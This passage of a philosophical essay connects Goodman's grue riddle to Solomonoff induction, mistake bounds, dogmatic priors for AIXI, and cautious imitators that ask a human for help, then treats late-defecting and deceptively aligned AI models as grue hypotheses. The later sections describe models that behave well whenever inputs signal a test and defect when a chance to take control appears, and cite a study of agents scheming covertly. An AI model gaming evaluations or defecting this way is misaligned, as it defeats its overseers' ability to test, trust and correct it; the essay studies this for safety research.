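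This test works against stored strings, but it does not exclude G. The program that imitates G takes only 40 bits, because G favours grue(1000), a fairly simple sequence, and that bias takes little room to describe. A stricter limit on length might exclude G, but the result would depend on the reference machine, since if G were the reference, U would be the machine that needed 40 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

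Their other defence is that the choice of machine matters only when there are few observations. Nobody predicts the colour of emeralds from observations of emeralds alone. If we put everything science has recorded in front of the emerald data, they argue, the string is so long that the choice of machine hardly affects the prediction.

Background knowledge helps against many grue-like hypotheses. Once the record includes optics and the chemistry of chromium, which gives emeralds their colour, a program that prints blue emeralds after the thousandth must also specify what happens to the light or the chromium, which makes it longer on an ordinary machine. But the same construction works on the longer string. A machine that reverses every bit after the end of the present scientific record agrees with U about everything in that record, and the program that imitates it is still only a few dozen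 bits long. Adding background knowledge therefore moves the earliest possible switch to the end of that knowledge, but gives no new reason to choose one machine over the other.

### Convergence or computability

Another difficulty is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. To find K(x), we would have to know which of the shorter programs eventually print x. Some of them run forever, and Turing showed that no general procedure can identify these. The usual reply is that we can approximate the method, for instance by stopping every program after a fixed time and using the shortest one that has printed x by then. Solomonoff thought of the full theory as a "gold standard" for practical methods.

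Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the reply about convergence. Different Solomonoff priors agree in the long run because each gives some probability to every computable sequence, so none gives zero probability to anything that another gives positive probability. No computable prior can give some probability to every computable sequence.

The proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Given any such prior, we can build a sequence of emeralds in which the next stone is blue whenever the prior gives green a probability of at least 1/2, and green otherwise. A computer can produce this sequence because it can calculate the prior. But the prior never gives the correct colour a probability above 1/2, however long the sequence has followed its rule. It therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of zero, and a person who uses this prior will never learn the pattern.

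Two approximations can have different blind spots of this kind, so one may give a positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. The theorem about convergence then no longer applies. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that, in such a case, one of the priors implies a positive chance that the two will move towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Neth concludes that defenders of the method must either keep the guarantee of convergence and accept that nobody can use the method, or use an approximation and lose the guarantee. They could allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would assume more about the world than that a computer could produce it.

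The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that Solomonoff found a universal method, but it matters less for emeralds. "Green" and the grue hypotheses are easy to compute, so any sensible approximation will include them all, and two such approximations would probably agree soon after t. The problem with emeralds arises before t, when even the ideal versions can disagree, as Neth also notes.

### What the preference for short programs contributes

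Defenders of Solomonoff's method often say that it justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The method prefers short programs and provably learns every computable sequence, which may suggest that it learns them *because* it prefers short programs.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts this. The proof that the method succeeds relies only on every hypothesis on the list having positive weight. As in case (b), the sizes of the weights affect how quickly the probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1, but not whether it does, so the proof gives no reason to assign larger weights to shorter programs.

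The link between a hypothesis's prior probability and its length is also weaker than it looks. Sterkenburg points out that we could generate the machine's programs with a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten instead of a fair one. Two programs of equal length could then get very different weights, but the family of priors across all universal machines would be exactly the same. More generally, we can turn any prior into a code that gives shorter names to more probable hypotheses. So saying that grue is improbable because it takes longer to describe may only restate a prior in terms of the code that matches it.

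Some preference for short descriptions is unavoidable, because there are only finitely many programs of each length and infinitely many lengths. Under any prior, only finitely many hypotheses can have a probability of one in a million or more, so all sufficiently long ones must have less than that. But this doesn't help us choose between "green" and grue(1000), because both have short programs.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory is useful as an ideal to approximate. Any practical prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior therefore excludes no practical method, and seems to amount to considering as many hypotheses as possible. Every method that a computer can run works well on some kinds of data and badly on others. Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to ask which kinds of data suit a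 given method, including when the method is a neural network with a bias towards simple functions.

This is a persuasive criticism of the theorem, but it leaves open whether preferring short descriptions in some *particular* language is good. That would depend on how well the language suits the world.

### Vocabulary in larger problems

Computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, offers a more limited defence of simplicity. Someone whose language has "grue" and "bleen" but not "green" and "blue" has to use a long phrase for each missing colour, which at worst makes every description several times longer. If the language allows definitions, she can define "green" once and use the word from then on, which adds only a fixed number of bits.

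Forty extra bits are a large part of a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down, but a negligible part of one that takes a million. The number of random examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the length of the hypotheses, so keeping the error rate below 1% with another 40 bits takes only about 2,800 more examples, however large the problem is. On this view, grue matters mainly in small problems. The exception is a language that cannot express a hypothesis at all, or can do so only at enormous length.

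The argument is right about the size of descriptions and about random samples. It doesn't extend, or claim to extend, to Goodman's sample, which contains no stones from after t. Under a simplicity prior, the odds between two hypotheses also depend on the difference between their lengths, not their ratio. If two hypotheses of about a million bits differ by 40 bits, the shorter is still about a trillion times as probable.

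### Tying simplicity to measurement

In his new solution to the riddle, Scorzato accepts that a theory's length means nothing if the language can be chosen freely. He supposes that a physicist collects all the assumptions of a theory into one quantity, Ξ, and restates the theory as "Ξ = 0". Every theory is then equally short. He proposes to limit which restatements are allowed based on what people can measure.

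Scorzato starts by postulating that the range of error in a single direct measurement is always *convex*, which means roughly that if two values are in the range, so is every value between them. For example, a single reading of a room thermometer may give 20 degrees, give or take one, but it won't give "either 19 to 21 degrees or 29 to 31".

Suppose someone examines an emerald so close to t that she cannot tell from her clock whether t has passed. Her instrument gives a narrow range of greens. In terms of grue and bleen, this result becomes two separate ranges, one grue and one bleen, with a gap between them. So she measured green directly but worked out grue from a colour and a time.

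Scorzato then defines a theory's complexity as the length of the assumptions in its shortest logically equivalent version that keeps the same quantities measurable with the same precision. "Ξ = 0" usually fails this condition, because nobody has an instrument that measures Ξ. A theory stated in terms of grue must also include a way to obtain grue from colour and time, which makes it longer. Scientists should reject a theory if a rival is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and better in one of these respects.

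He also applies the idea to a German joke that the city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who says they have lived there is lying. A believer could define "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. "Ξ-people rarely lie" is then as short as "people rarely lie". But to use the new word throughout science, researchers would have to find out whether the subjects of every study had claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, and they have no such records. Similarly, nobody can tell whether an old emerald in a drawer is grue without a record of when someone first examined it.

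The obvious objection is that someone could build an instrument that detects grue directly, like the sensor Thorn and Schurz gave to Tamara. Scorzato answers that such an instrument would either be less precise near t or depend on new physical laws, which would make the theory longer.

Scorzato's proposal is weakest where it lets each theory say which of its quantities people can measure directly, provided that the ranges of error are convex. A defender of grue could say that our present instruments already detect grue. Before t, a device that responds to green and one that responds to grue give the same reading for every stone. To know that a colorimeter will keep responding to the same wavelengths after t, we have to project "green" rather than "grue" for the colorimeter itself. If the defender treats grue as what the device measures, then *green* has a gap in its range of error near t.

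Scorzato can reply that he takes the preference for concise theories as a working assumption and asks whether it correctly describes the choices that scientists agree on. He isn't trying to prove that future emeralds will be green. His approach answers Goodman's question about which assumptions people make better than an undefined appeal to simplicity does, but it gives someone who doubts those assumptions no independent reason to accept them.

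### The assumption that would settle projectibility

Simplicity settles which predicates are projectible if we add an assumption about the world. We have to fix a universal machine before looking at the data, and assume that the shorter a rule is *on this machine*, the more likely the process behind our observations is to follow it. If the machine is U, and switching at date t adds 30 bits plus the K(t) bits needed to describe t, "green" begins with odds of about 2^(30 + K(t)) to 1 over grue(t). Assuming only that the world is simple is not enough, because a world in which all emeralds are grue(1000) is just as simple on G as an all-green world is on U.

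This is a model in Sober's sense, and it plays much the same role as Lewis's natural properties or Thorn and Schurz's sampling assumptions. One advantage is that it assigns a numerical penalty to each switching date, rather than just classifying "grue" as a bad predicate. We can also extend the method to switching conditions that are not dates.

There is some evidence that ordinary ways of measuring length suit our world. Rathmanner and Hutter report that researchers used standard file compression, as a rough substitute for K, to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA alone. The same technique produced a family tree of more than 50 languages. But a machine that reverses its output only after the last of these successes would have done equally well on all of them.

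We do not need to know the right machine exactly. Suppose the length of each hypothesis on the right machine is within 40 bits of its length on U. The gap between "green" and a rival could then differ by at most 80 bits, which would happen if the right machine made "green" 40 bits longer and the rival 40 bits shorter. So if grue(t) is more than 80 bits longer than "green" on U, it is also longer on the right machine. Nearly all switching dates of a thousand bits make grue(t) longer by far more than 80 bits, because they have no pattern. A switch after emerald 2^1000 makes it only about 45 bits longer on U, which is too little to guarantee that it is longer on the right machine.

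## Predicting well without identifying the true hypothesis

Predicting the next emerald does not always require choosing between "green" and its rivals. If every hypothesis that still fits the evidence makes the same prediction about the next stone, it doesn't matter which of them is true. Because of this, a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses weighted by their posterior probabilities, can go wrong only a limited number of times, even if the evidence never distinguishes some rivals from the true hypothesis.

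### A limit on the number of mistakes

The limit is easiest to prove when each hypothesis assigns every emerald a definite colour. The predictor adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict green, does the same for blue, and predicts the colour with the larger total. If the totals are equal, it can choose either colour.

Whenever this predictor makes a mistake, the hypotheses that shared its prediction had at least half of the surviving weight, and the new stone eliminates all of them. So each mistake leaves at most half of the weight that was there before. The weights add up to 1 at the start, which means that at most 2^−m is left after m mistakes. The evidence never eliminates the true hypothesis, so its prior weight w is always part of what is left. Therefore w ≤ 2^−m, or

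m ≤ log₂(1/w).

In case (b), grue(3) has a prior of 1/16, so the predictor makes at most four mistakes if grue(3) is true. It actually makes one, because it predicts green until the fourth emerald turns out to be blue. If grue(1000) is true, the limit is 1,001 mistakes, but the predictor still makes only one.

The same proof works from any later point, with the posterior in place of the prior. Once the true hypothesis has more than half of the surviving weight, log₂(1/w) is below 1, so the predictor makes no more mistakes.

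Sterkenburg gives a related result that does not assume that any of the hypotheses is true. Predictions are scored by *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. On any sequence, a mixture's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of a hypothesis with prior weight w, because the mixture's probability for the whole sequence is a sum that includes w times that hypothesis's probability. But doing nearly as well as the best hypothesis on the list is of little use if they all predict badly.

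### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff proved a similar limit in 1978 for sequences that come from a chance process. Let μ be the true process, and let eₜ be the difference between the probability of green that Solomonoff's method gives for emerald t and the probability that μ gives. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result as

E[e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

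leaving out a small constant. E stands for the average over the sequences that μ might produce, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates μ's probabilities.

The proof compares the probabilities that the mixture and μ give to whole sequences. The mixture includes μ with a weight of about 2^−K(μ), so it gives any sequence at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 on average, however long the sequence is. This average is a sum of one term for each prediction, and each term is at least twice the average squared error of that prediction, so the average squared errors add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

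If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 35. Each prediction that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so on average fewer than 3,500 predictions in an endless sequence can be that far off.

Hutter points out that a finite total of squared errors does not by itself limit the number of wrong guesses, because errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum even though their squares have a finite one. But he also proved that if someone who knew μ would guess wrong only finitely often, so would someone using Solomonoff's method. If the outcomes are random, like coin flips, even someone who knew μ would keep making mistakes, and the additional mistakes from using Solomonoff's method grow at most in proportion to the square root of that person's total.

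Solomonoff's bound assumes that μ is in the mixture, so some program must be able to calculate μ's probabilities. Sterkenburg calls this an inductive assumption like any other. It rules out few of the hypotheses anyone has thought of, but we have no obvious way to check that nature produces only computable sequences. Any predictor we could actually run has a much shorter list of hypotheses, and it is a far stronger assumption that the true hypothesis is on that list.

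### The clerk and the twin

Suppose a bank wants a program to approve or refuse payments as one of its clerks would. The program considers many policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. The clerk's true policy has a prior weight of 2^−30. Another policy, a late-defecting twin, has a prior weight of 2^−28. It makes the same decisions as the clerk until the first request for more than $50 million, which the clerk would refuse and the twin would approve.

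The odds stay at 4 to 1 in favor of the twin until the large request arrives. Suppose that by then the clerk's decisions have eliminated every other policy, so the twin has a posterior of 4/5 and the true policy has 1/5. The program follows the twin and approves the payment. When the bank finds out that the clerk would have refused, this eliminates the twin, and the program makes no more mistakes.

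The limit for a policy with this weight is 30 mistakes. The program made at most 27 mistakes while eliminating all the other policies, and one more because of the twin. If it had reported probabilities instead, it would have given refusal a probability of 1/5, for a squared error of 0.64. Solomonoff's proof works for any mixture if we replace K(μ) with log₂(1/w), and here it limits the total squared error to about 10.4.

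The bounds hold, but they do not limit when the mistake comes. Rathmanner and Hutter write that total bounds "say nothing about the nth prediction itself". The large request could be the tenth or the ten-billionth, so a long run of correct decisions does not mean that the last mistake is in the past.

Later results give tighter bounds by taking the observations so far into account. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the remaining error by the number of bits needed to describe the true process *given those observations*, plus the bits needed to specify how many there have been. In one of its examples, the first observation contains about six million bits and determines everything that follows. Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors here, while the newer one allows only a few. In the bank, the program can make at most two further mistakes, because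 the true policy has a posterior of 1/5 and log₂ 5 is about 2.3. But as long as the twin has more weight than the true policy, no correct bound for this program can be lower than one mistake.

As with the forager's mushrooms, the count also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. Paying $60 million to a fraudster counts the same as refusing a $20 refund. We can convert the limit on mistakes into a limit on losses by multiplying it by the largest loss a single decision could cause, but this doesn't reassure us if one decision could ruin the bank.

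### Actions that nobody tries

The program could correct its mistake because the bank found out what the clerk would have done. People often see only the results of the action they took, so a false belief about the alternatives can last indefinitely.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has a prior like Solomonoff's over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes with a small total error, but it generally doesn't learn to predict the results of actions it never takes.

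Leike and Hutter's main example is a *dogmatic prior*, which can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For a given computable policy π, the prior combines an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, with another environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. The prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

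With ε = 0.01, ν has about 99% of the probability after rescaling. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so the probability of ν stays at about 99%. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from any other action, because it can then get a reward only if ξ is right, which has a probability of about 1%. It will therefore follow π for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

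Suppose that the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and that π gets only every third bit right. With this dogmatic prior, AIXI averages 1/3, although it could average 1/2 by tossing a coin. Meanwhile it may predict its own poor rewards very accurately. (An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes, because the threat lies in the future.)

The environment ν is a grue-like hypothesis whose switching condition is disobedience. If the woman examining emeralds keeps going, she will reach number 1001 and learn whether grue(1000) was true. AIXI never learns whether ν is true, because its belief in ν keeps it from disobeying.

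Leike and Hutter think a machine with such a prior should count as unnatural. But if π and ε are easy to describe, a short program can imitate that machine, so that machine is as hard to exclude as the gruesome machine G.

An agent can overcome a dogmatic prior by exploring, which means deliberately trying actions that look bad. To explore enough, it would have to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains why a better learning algorithm cannot remove the danger. In one environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each round and action *b* leads to a state where the reward is zero forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In another, *a* and *b* are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first choice, and a wrong choice is permanent. Most guarantees for learning agents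 assume either that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after entering one.

Kosoy's solution lets the agent defer to an advisor whenever it is not confident that an action is safe. If the advisor never enters a trap and has at least some minimum chance of choosing the best action, both the reward the agent loses and how often it defers are limited. The proof covers a finite list of hypotheses.

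### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) extends this kind of caution to infinite lists of hypotheses. Its learner is designed to imitate a human demonstrator in a world that never restarts. Training never ends, because the learner can always query the demonstrator for the next action, though it does so less and less often.

The imitator has a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their posterior probabilities only on actions the demonstrator chose. At each step it ranks the models by posterior and forms a *top set* of every model whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the models ranked above it. Here α is a small number set in advance. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less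 than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking.

For example, if one top model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. It asks for help with probability 0.1.

In the bank example, the true policy and the twin agree about ordinary payments, so the imitator handles those itself. When the $60 million request arrives, the twin gives refusal a probability of zero and the true policy gives approval a probability of zero. The minimum probability for each action is therefore zero, so the imitator is certain to ask the clerk. The clerk refuses, which eliminates the twin before it can do any harm, even though it was four times as probable as the true policy.

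This works only if the truth is in the top set at the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there at every step with a probability of at least

1 − α/w,

where w is again the prior weight of the truth. The idea behind such results is that when data come from the true model, the *reciprocal* of its posterior does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. And as long as the posterior of the truth is above α, the truth must be in the top set, because the posteriors that the imitator compares it with cannot add up to more than 1. With w = 2^−30 and α = 2^−40, the chance that the truth ever drops out is less than one in a thousand.

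They also prove a limit on asking. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are A possible actions, then

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ A × α^−3 × (24/w + 12).

A finite total means that the probability of asking must fall towards zero, although the imitator may still ask infinitely often.

They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant request, the demonstrator decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, with probabilities that depend on the client. There are 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the requests, and no client ever left. If all the models start with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this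 case is about 2 × 10^50. The method did far better in this test than the theorem guarantees, and the limit is too loose to help estimate how many questions the imitator will ask.

Another theorem concerns the consequences of mistakes. If an event would be sufficiently improbable with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it is also improbable with the imitator acting, apart from the small chance that the true hypothesis leaves the top set. The theorem assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, but it doesn't assume any limit on how bad the event could be. The argument is that people already keep the worst disasters very improbable, so a good imitation of them should too. However, the guarantee is weak, because the upper bound on the event's probability with the imitator acting shrinks much more slowly than its probability with the demonstrator acting.

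### The price in questions

The majority predictor's limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. But because α has to be smaller than w, the imitator's limit on asking effectively grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know how far they could improve it.

The first author also posted the result on an AI alignment research forum, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Inner alignment means ensuring that training does not produce a model with the wrong goal. In the discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which caution inevitably has serious drawbacks.

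In a case with a thousand hypotheses, one of them true, a learner has a thousand decisions to make. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. On each of the other decisions, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are right. The learner therefore always sees one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others. If it always follows the majority, its only mistake will be the catastrophic one. To be safe, it has to keep asking, possibly on nearly every decision.

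In this case, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano guessed that the correct model of a person would have a prior below 2^−(10^14), in which case no one could ever answer enough questions.

Cohen replied that most false models would fail early and in large groups. A single paragraph of text would probably refute at least half of the models that began with more weight than the truth. The remaining models would mostly be ones that defect late. Even a twin with a thousand times the weight of the truth would take only one question to rule out, so the number of questions depends on how many such twins there are and whether they defect at different times. Christiano thought there could be very many. He argued in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that if the shortest treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be around 2^100 treacherous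 models simpler than the honest one, since there is room to add bits.

Kosoy suggested an algorithm that needs fewer questions. It assumes the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ and the dangerous hypotheses have a total prior of at most ε. It ignores every hypothesis with a prior below δ. To choose between two actions, it compares the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that favor each one. If the difference is more than ε, the dangerous hypotheses cannot have changed the result, so it takes the action with more weight. It also acts if the surviving hypotheses all agree. Otherwise, it asks.

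Each question eliminates about half of the surviving weight early on and at least one hypothesis later, so the total is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. In the bank example, δ is 2^−30 and ε is 2^−28 if the twin is the only dangerous policy, which gives 28 + 4, or about 32 questions. A limit of 1/w would have allowed about a billion.

Christiano accepted that this solves the problem for people whose behaviour is not random, if ε/δ is small, but he thought there was a significant chance that it is 2^100 or more. He also asked whether stopping to ask is always safe, since many AI systems might all stop at once. The bank can hold a payment until the clerk returns from lunch, but a program driving a car often can't wait.

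### When the truth is not on the list

All the imitator's guarantees assume *realisability*, meaning that one of its models is exactly right about the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this will often be unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They suggest that a sufficiently close model might be good enough, but have not proved it. Choosing α is also difficult, because it should be well below w, which nobody knows.

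This assumption matters more for the imitator than for an ordinary predictor, because the imitator's only warning is disagreement among the models. If every model in the top set is wrong about a payment in the same way, the imitator approves the payment without asking.

Computation is another obstacle. If the list contains only programs that run reasonably fast, a computer could in principle carry out the method, but it would have to keep track of an enormous number of programs. Christiano pointed out that training a neural network is more like searching for the single best hypothesis, and that running many hypotheses side by side could take a great deal of computation. Another participant in the discussion thought that most of the danger comes from the ways ordinary training differs from Bayesian updating. The theorem shows that a learner can guard against a twin it considers more probable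 than the truth, but not that any existing training method produces such a learner.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond more broadly to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction, including the argument from deceptive alignment, and conclude that all six are flawed.

### Caution beyond imitation

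A developer may want a system that does better than the person it learned from. A common method is to train it for reward while penalising it for departing from an imitator's behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator is a poor choice for this, because it gives some probability to strange actions that it cannot confidently rule out, and the system can exploit them. In the bank, the ordinary mixture gives a probability of 4/5 to approving the $60 million payment. If the penalty is the action's surprisal under the imitator, measured in bits, the penalty for approval is only about a third of a bit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends using the cautious imitator, which gives approval a probability of zero, and letting the system ask for help when necessary.

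Asking about every disagreement is wasteful if most disagreements are harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that considers many interpretations of its safety rules and rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible one counts it as dangerous. A disagreement between two hypotheses about a $20 refund would then not stop the AI from acting. But someone has to decide how plausible an interpretation must be, which is the same difficulty as choosing α.

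Other recent work looks for guarantees about disasters instead of mistakes in general. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that some earlier results imply only that the *average* chance of catastrophe per step goes to zero. If that average is 1% over the first 10,000 steps and 0.1% over the first million, the expected number of catastrophes still rises from 100 to 1,000. The paper gives conditions under which the *total* chance goes to zero for an agent that can consult a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also studies an agent that tries to follow a mentor and asks for help when it needs to.

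## A model that defects later as a grue hypothesis

The twin in the bank example copies the clerk until someone requests more than $50 million, much as grue emeralds are green until t. The same comparison applies to any model that defects later.

| Emeralds | AI models |
|---|---|
| An emerald | A situation that the model meets |
| Its colour | What the model does in that situation |
| Green | Conduct that the developers intended |
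| Blue | Conduct that they did not intend |
| Time t | The switching condition |
| The emeralds examined by t | The situations in training and testing |
| "All emeralds are green" | "The model always behaves as intended" |
| "All emeralds are grue(t)" | "The model behaves as intended until the switching condition, and not afterwards" |

A model that defects later need not change at the switching condition, just as Goodman's emeralds never change colour. Once training ends, a network's weights stay the same unless someone adjusts them. The model can therefore follow one fixed rule throughout, and the situations in which that rule leads to bad conduct may not have come up yet, like blue marbles at the bottom of a jar. Developers do often adjust a model after release, however, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's answers cannot guarantee that it will still behave well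 after a later update.

A stone can be grue without containing any information about the date, because being grue depends partly on when someone examined it. A network computes its outputs from its inputs, so it can respond only to what the inputs reveal. A network that switches in 2030 therefore switches when its input suggests that the year is 2030, and a developer can test for this by typing in a false date. The warehouse engineers could likewise have tried their parcel network under yellow lamps before moving it. Nobody can run such a test in advance on emerald 1001. The switching condition in Bostrom's scenario is much harder to stage than a date or a lamp, because a system strong enough to defeat its developers may also be good at telling a real opportunity from a fake one.

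### Two inductions

Discussions of late defection often conflate two inductions. During training, an algorithm goes from a finite set of examples to one of the many functions that fit them. After training, developers try to infer that function from the model's behaviour.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) relates Goodman's riddle to what networks learn from data. Like Quine, it traces people's sense of similarity to what was useful to their ancestors. A network doesn't inherit this sense, so it may generalise from features that people would never have chosen. It relies instead on the inductive bias of its training algorithm, which is whatever makes the algorithm arrive at one function rather than another when both fit the examples.

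The developers' evidence, unlike the algorithm's, is what the model has done, and their hypotheses are the functions that training could have produced. They also break ties differently from the algorithm, and they can remain undecided, whereas training always ends with some function.

Suppose the parcel network's engineers trained a hundred similar networks last year, all under white lamps, and later tried them under yellow ones. Ninety still sorted correctly because they had learned to read the addresses, and ten failed because they relied on the colour of the labels. If nothing else distinguishes this year's network, a reasonable prior for the hypothesis that it reads addresses is about 0.9. Sorting a million parcels correctly under white lamps won't change that probability, because the hypothesis that it reads addresses and the hypothesis that it relies on label colour both predict this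 result.

This prior describes a real chance process. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a given procedure has a definite chance of producing each function. Sober complained that nobody can say this about the laws of nature, because they were not drawn from a collection of possible laws. Developers are better off than Goodman here, because they can repeat the process that produced their model and see which other functions it produces. They still have to assume that the next training run will resemble the earlier ones, and that they can recognise the bad function when training produces it.

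Training's induction from data and the developers' induction from tests can each go wrong without the other. Training might select the intended function while the developers remain unsure that it did, or it might select a late-defecting function while they are confident that it did not. So a proof that tests cannot distinguish the two functions does not make the late-defecting one likely. Evidence that training usually selects good functions also does not show that it did so this time.

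### What finite tests can identify

We can state the developers' problem as a theorem. A *policy* gives the probability of each action a model might take, depending on the interaction so far and on any signs in its input that correlate with being tested. Such a sign might be a message announcing a test, or just the way in which evaluators tend to format their questions. A model's behaviour can depend on these signs even if it has no concept of a test. The theorem assumes that

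- evaluators observe the model only in a finite set of situations, which does not include every situation it could meet;
- the candidate policies include some that respond to signs of being tested; and
- two of the candidates, one aligned and one not, give every action the same probability throughout the tests but differ in some situation outside them.

Under these assumptions, any given set of test results is equally likely whichever of the two policies the model follows. The tests can therefore narrow the candidates to a class of policies, but cannot identify which policy in that class the model follows.

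The proof starts from the record of a test, which consists of the evaluator's moves and the model's replies. The record's probability is the product of the probabilities of each move and reply, given what came before. The evaluator's moves have the same probabilities under both policies, and by the third assumption so do the replies, so the record is equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for any record the tests could produce, and the tests don't change the odds between the policies.

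The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion, and anyone can construct a pair of functions that satisfies it. The second assumption explains why more testing doesn't solve the problem. A model that responds to signs of being tested can pass any number of tests, as long as every test contains such a sign. If a model could not respond to these signs, evaluators could draw their test situations at random from real use, and a model that often misbehaved in real use would probably misbehave in the tests too. Statistical learning theory gives this guarantee for random samples.

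How much the model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use depends on how well its inputs distinguish the two. Suppose we mix equal numbers of test inputs and real ones, and the best possible guesser, who sees only an input, identifies its kind correctly 60% of the time. Then no model can behave perfectly in the tests and misbehave on 25% of the real inputs, because we could use that model as a better guesser. We would answer "real" whenever it misbehaved and "test" otherwise, and we would be right about all the tests and a quarter of the real inputs, which is 62.5% overall. In general, a difference of d between the two rates of misbehaviour makes us right with probability 1/2 + d/2, so here the difference can be at most 20 percentage points.

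More realistic tests therefore limit how often a model that passes them can misbehave later. They do much less to rule out a rare but serious defection. Suppose one real input in a million offers a chance to take control, and a model misbehaves only on those. If we used its behaviour to guess whether an input was a test or real, we would be right 50.00005% of the time. Such a model could pass tests that are almost impossible to recognise and still defect later.

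### What emeralds cannot do

Emeralds meet Jackson's condition, since a green emerald would have been green even if nobody had examined it. We often don't know whether a model meets it. If a model refuses a request during a test, it would also have refused without the test if it always behaves as intended, but it might not have if it is a late-defecting model. Whether the condition holds is therefore part of what developers are trying to find out. Mineralogists have a well-tested theory of why emeralds are green, in which observation plays no part, but developers have no comparable theory of their models and know that models increasingly recognise tests.

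The parcel network would have sorted the same parcels correctly if nobody had been watching, so Jackson's condition doesn't count against projecting its success. The projection still fails, because every parcel in the sample was under a white lamp.

A deceptively aligned model also has a reason to switch. A grue hypothesis gives no cause for the emeralds found after t to be blue, and most people would want one before taking the idea seriously. A deceptively aligned model's reason for behaving well disappears once its developers can no longer correct it. The model changes at that point if we describe it by its conduct, but not if we describe it by its goal, because it does whatever best serves that goal throughout.

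Someone who speaks of "grue" and "bleen" could similarly claim that grue stones are the uniform ones. But the claim about the model is better supported, because a goal could be a real feature of the network that causes its behavior both before and after the switch. Nobody has suggested anything inside a stone that could similarly explain why it is grue. This is a reason to give deceptive models a higher prior than models that switch for no reason, though how much higher depends on how often training produces such goals.

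*SchemeArena* (2026) varied the circumstances of AI agents to see what makes them scheme, for example by covertly pursuing an objective. An explicit long-term goal made the largest difference, raising the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in all four models tested (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Some scheming occurred even without a stated goal, pressure or any instruction to scheme. These models are old by current standards. The result supports the step from having a long-term goal to scheming, but because the researchers supplied the goal, it doesn't show how often training produces a model that already has one.

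A reason to switch also makes the switching condition less arbitrary. The switch in grue(t) could come at any emerald, whereas a deceptive model would wait for an apparently good opportunity. This gives developers some idea of which situations to test, but the model could also suspect that those situations are tests.

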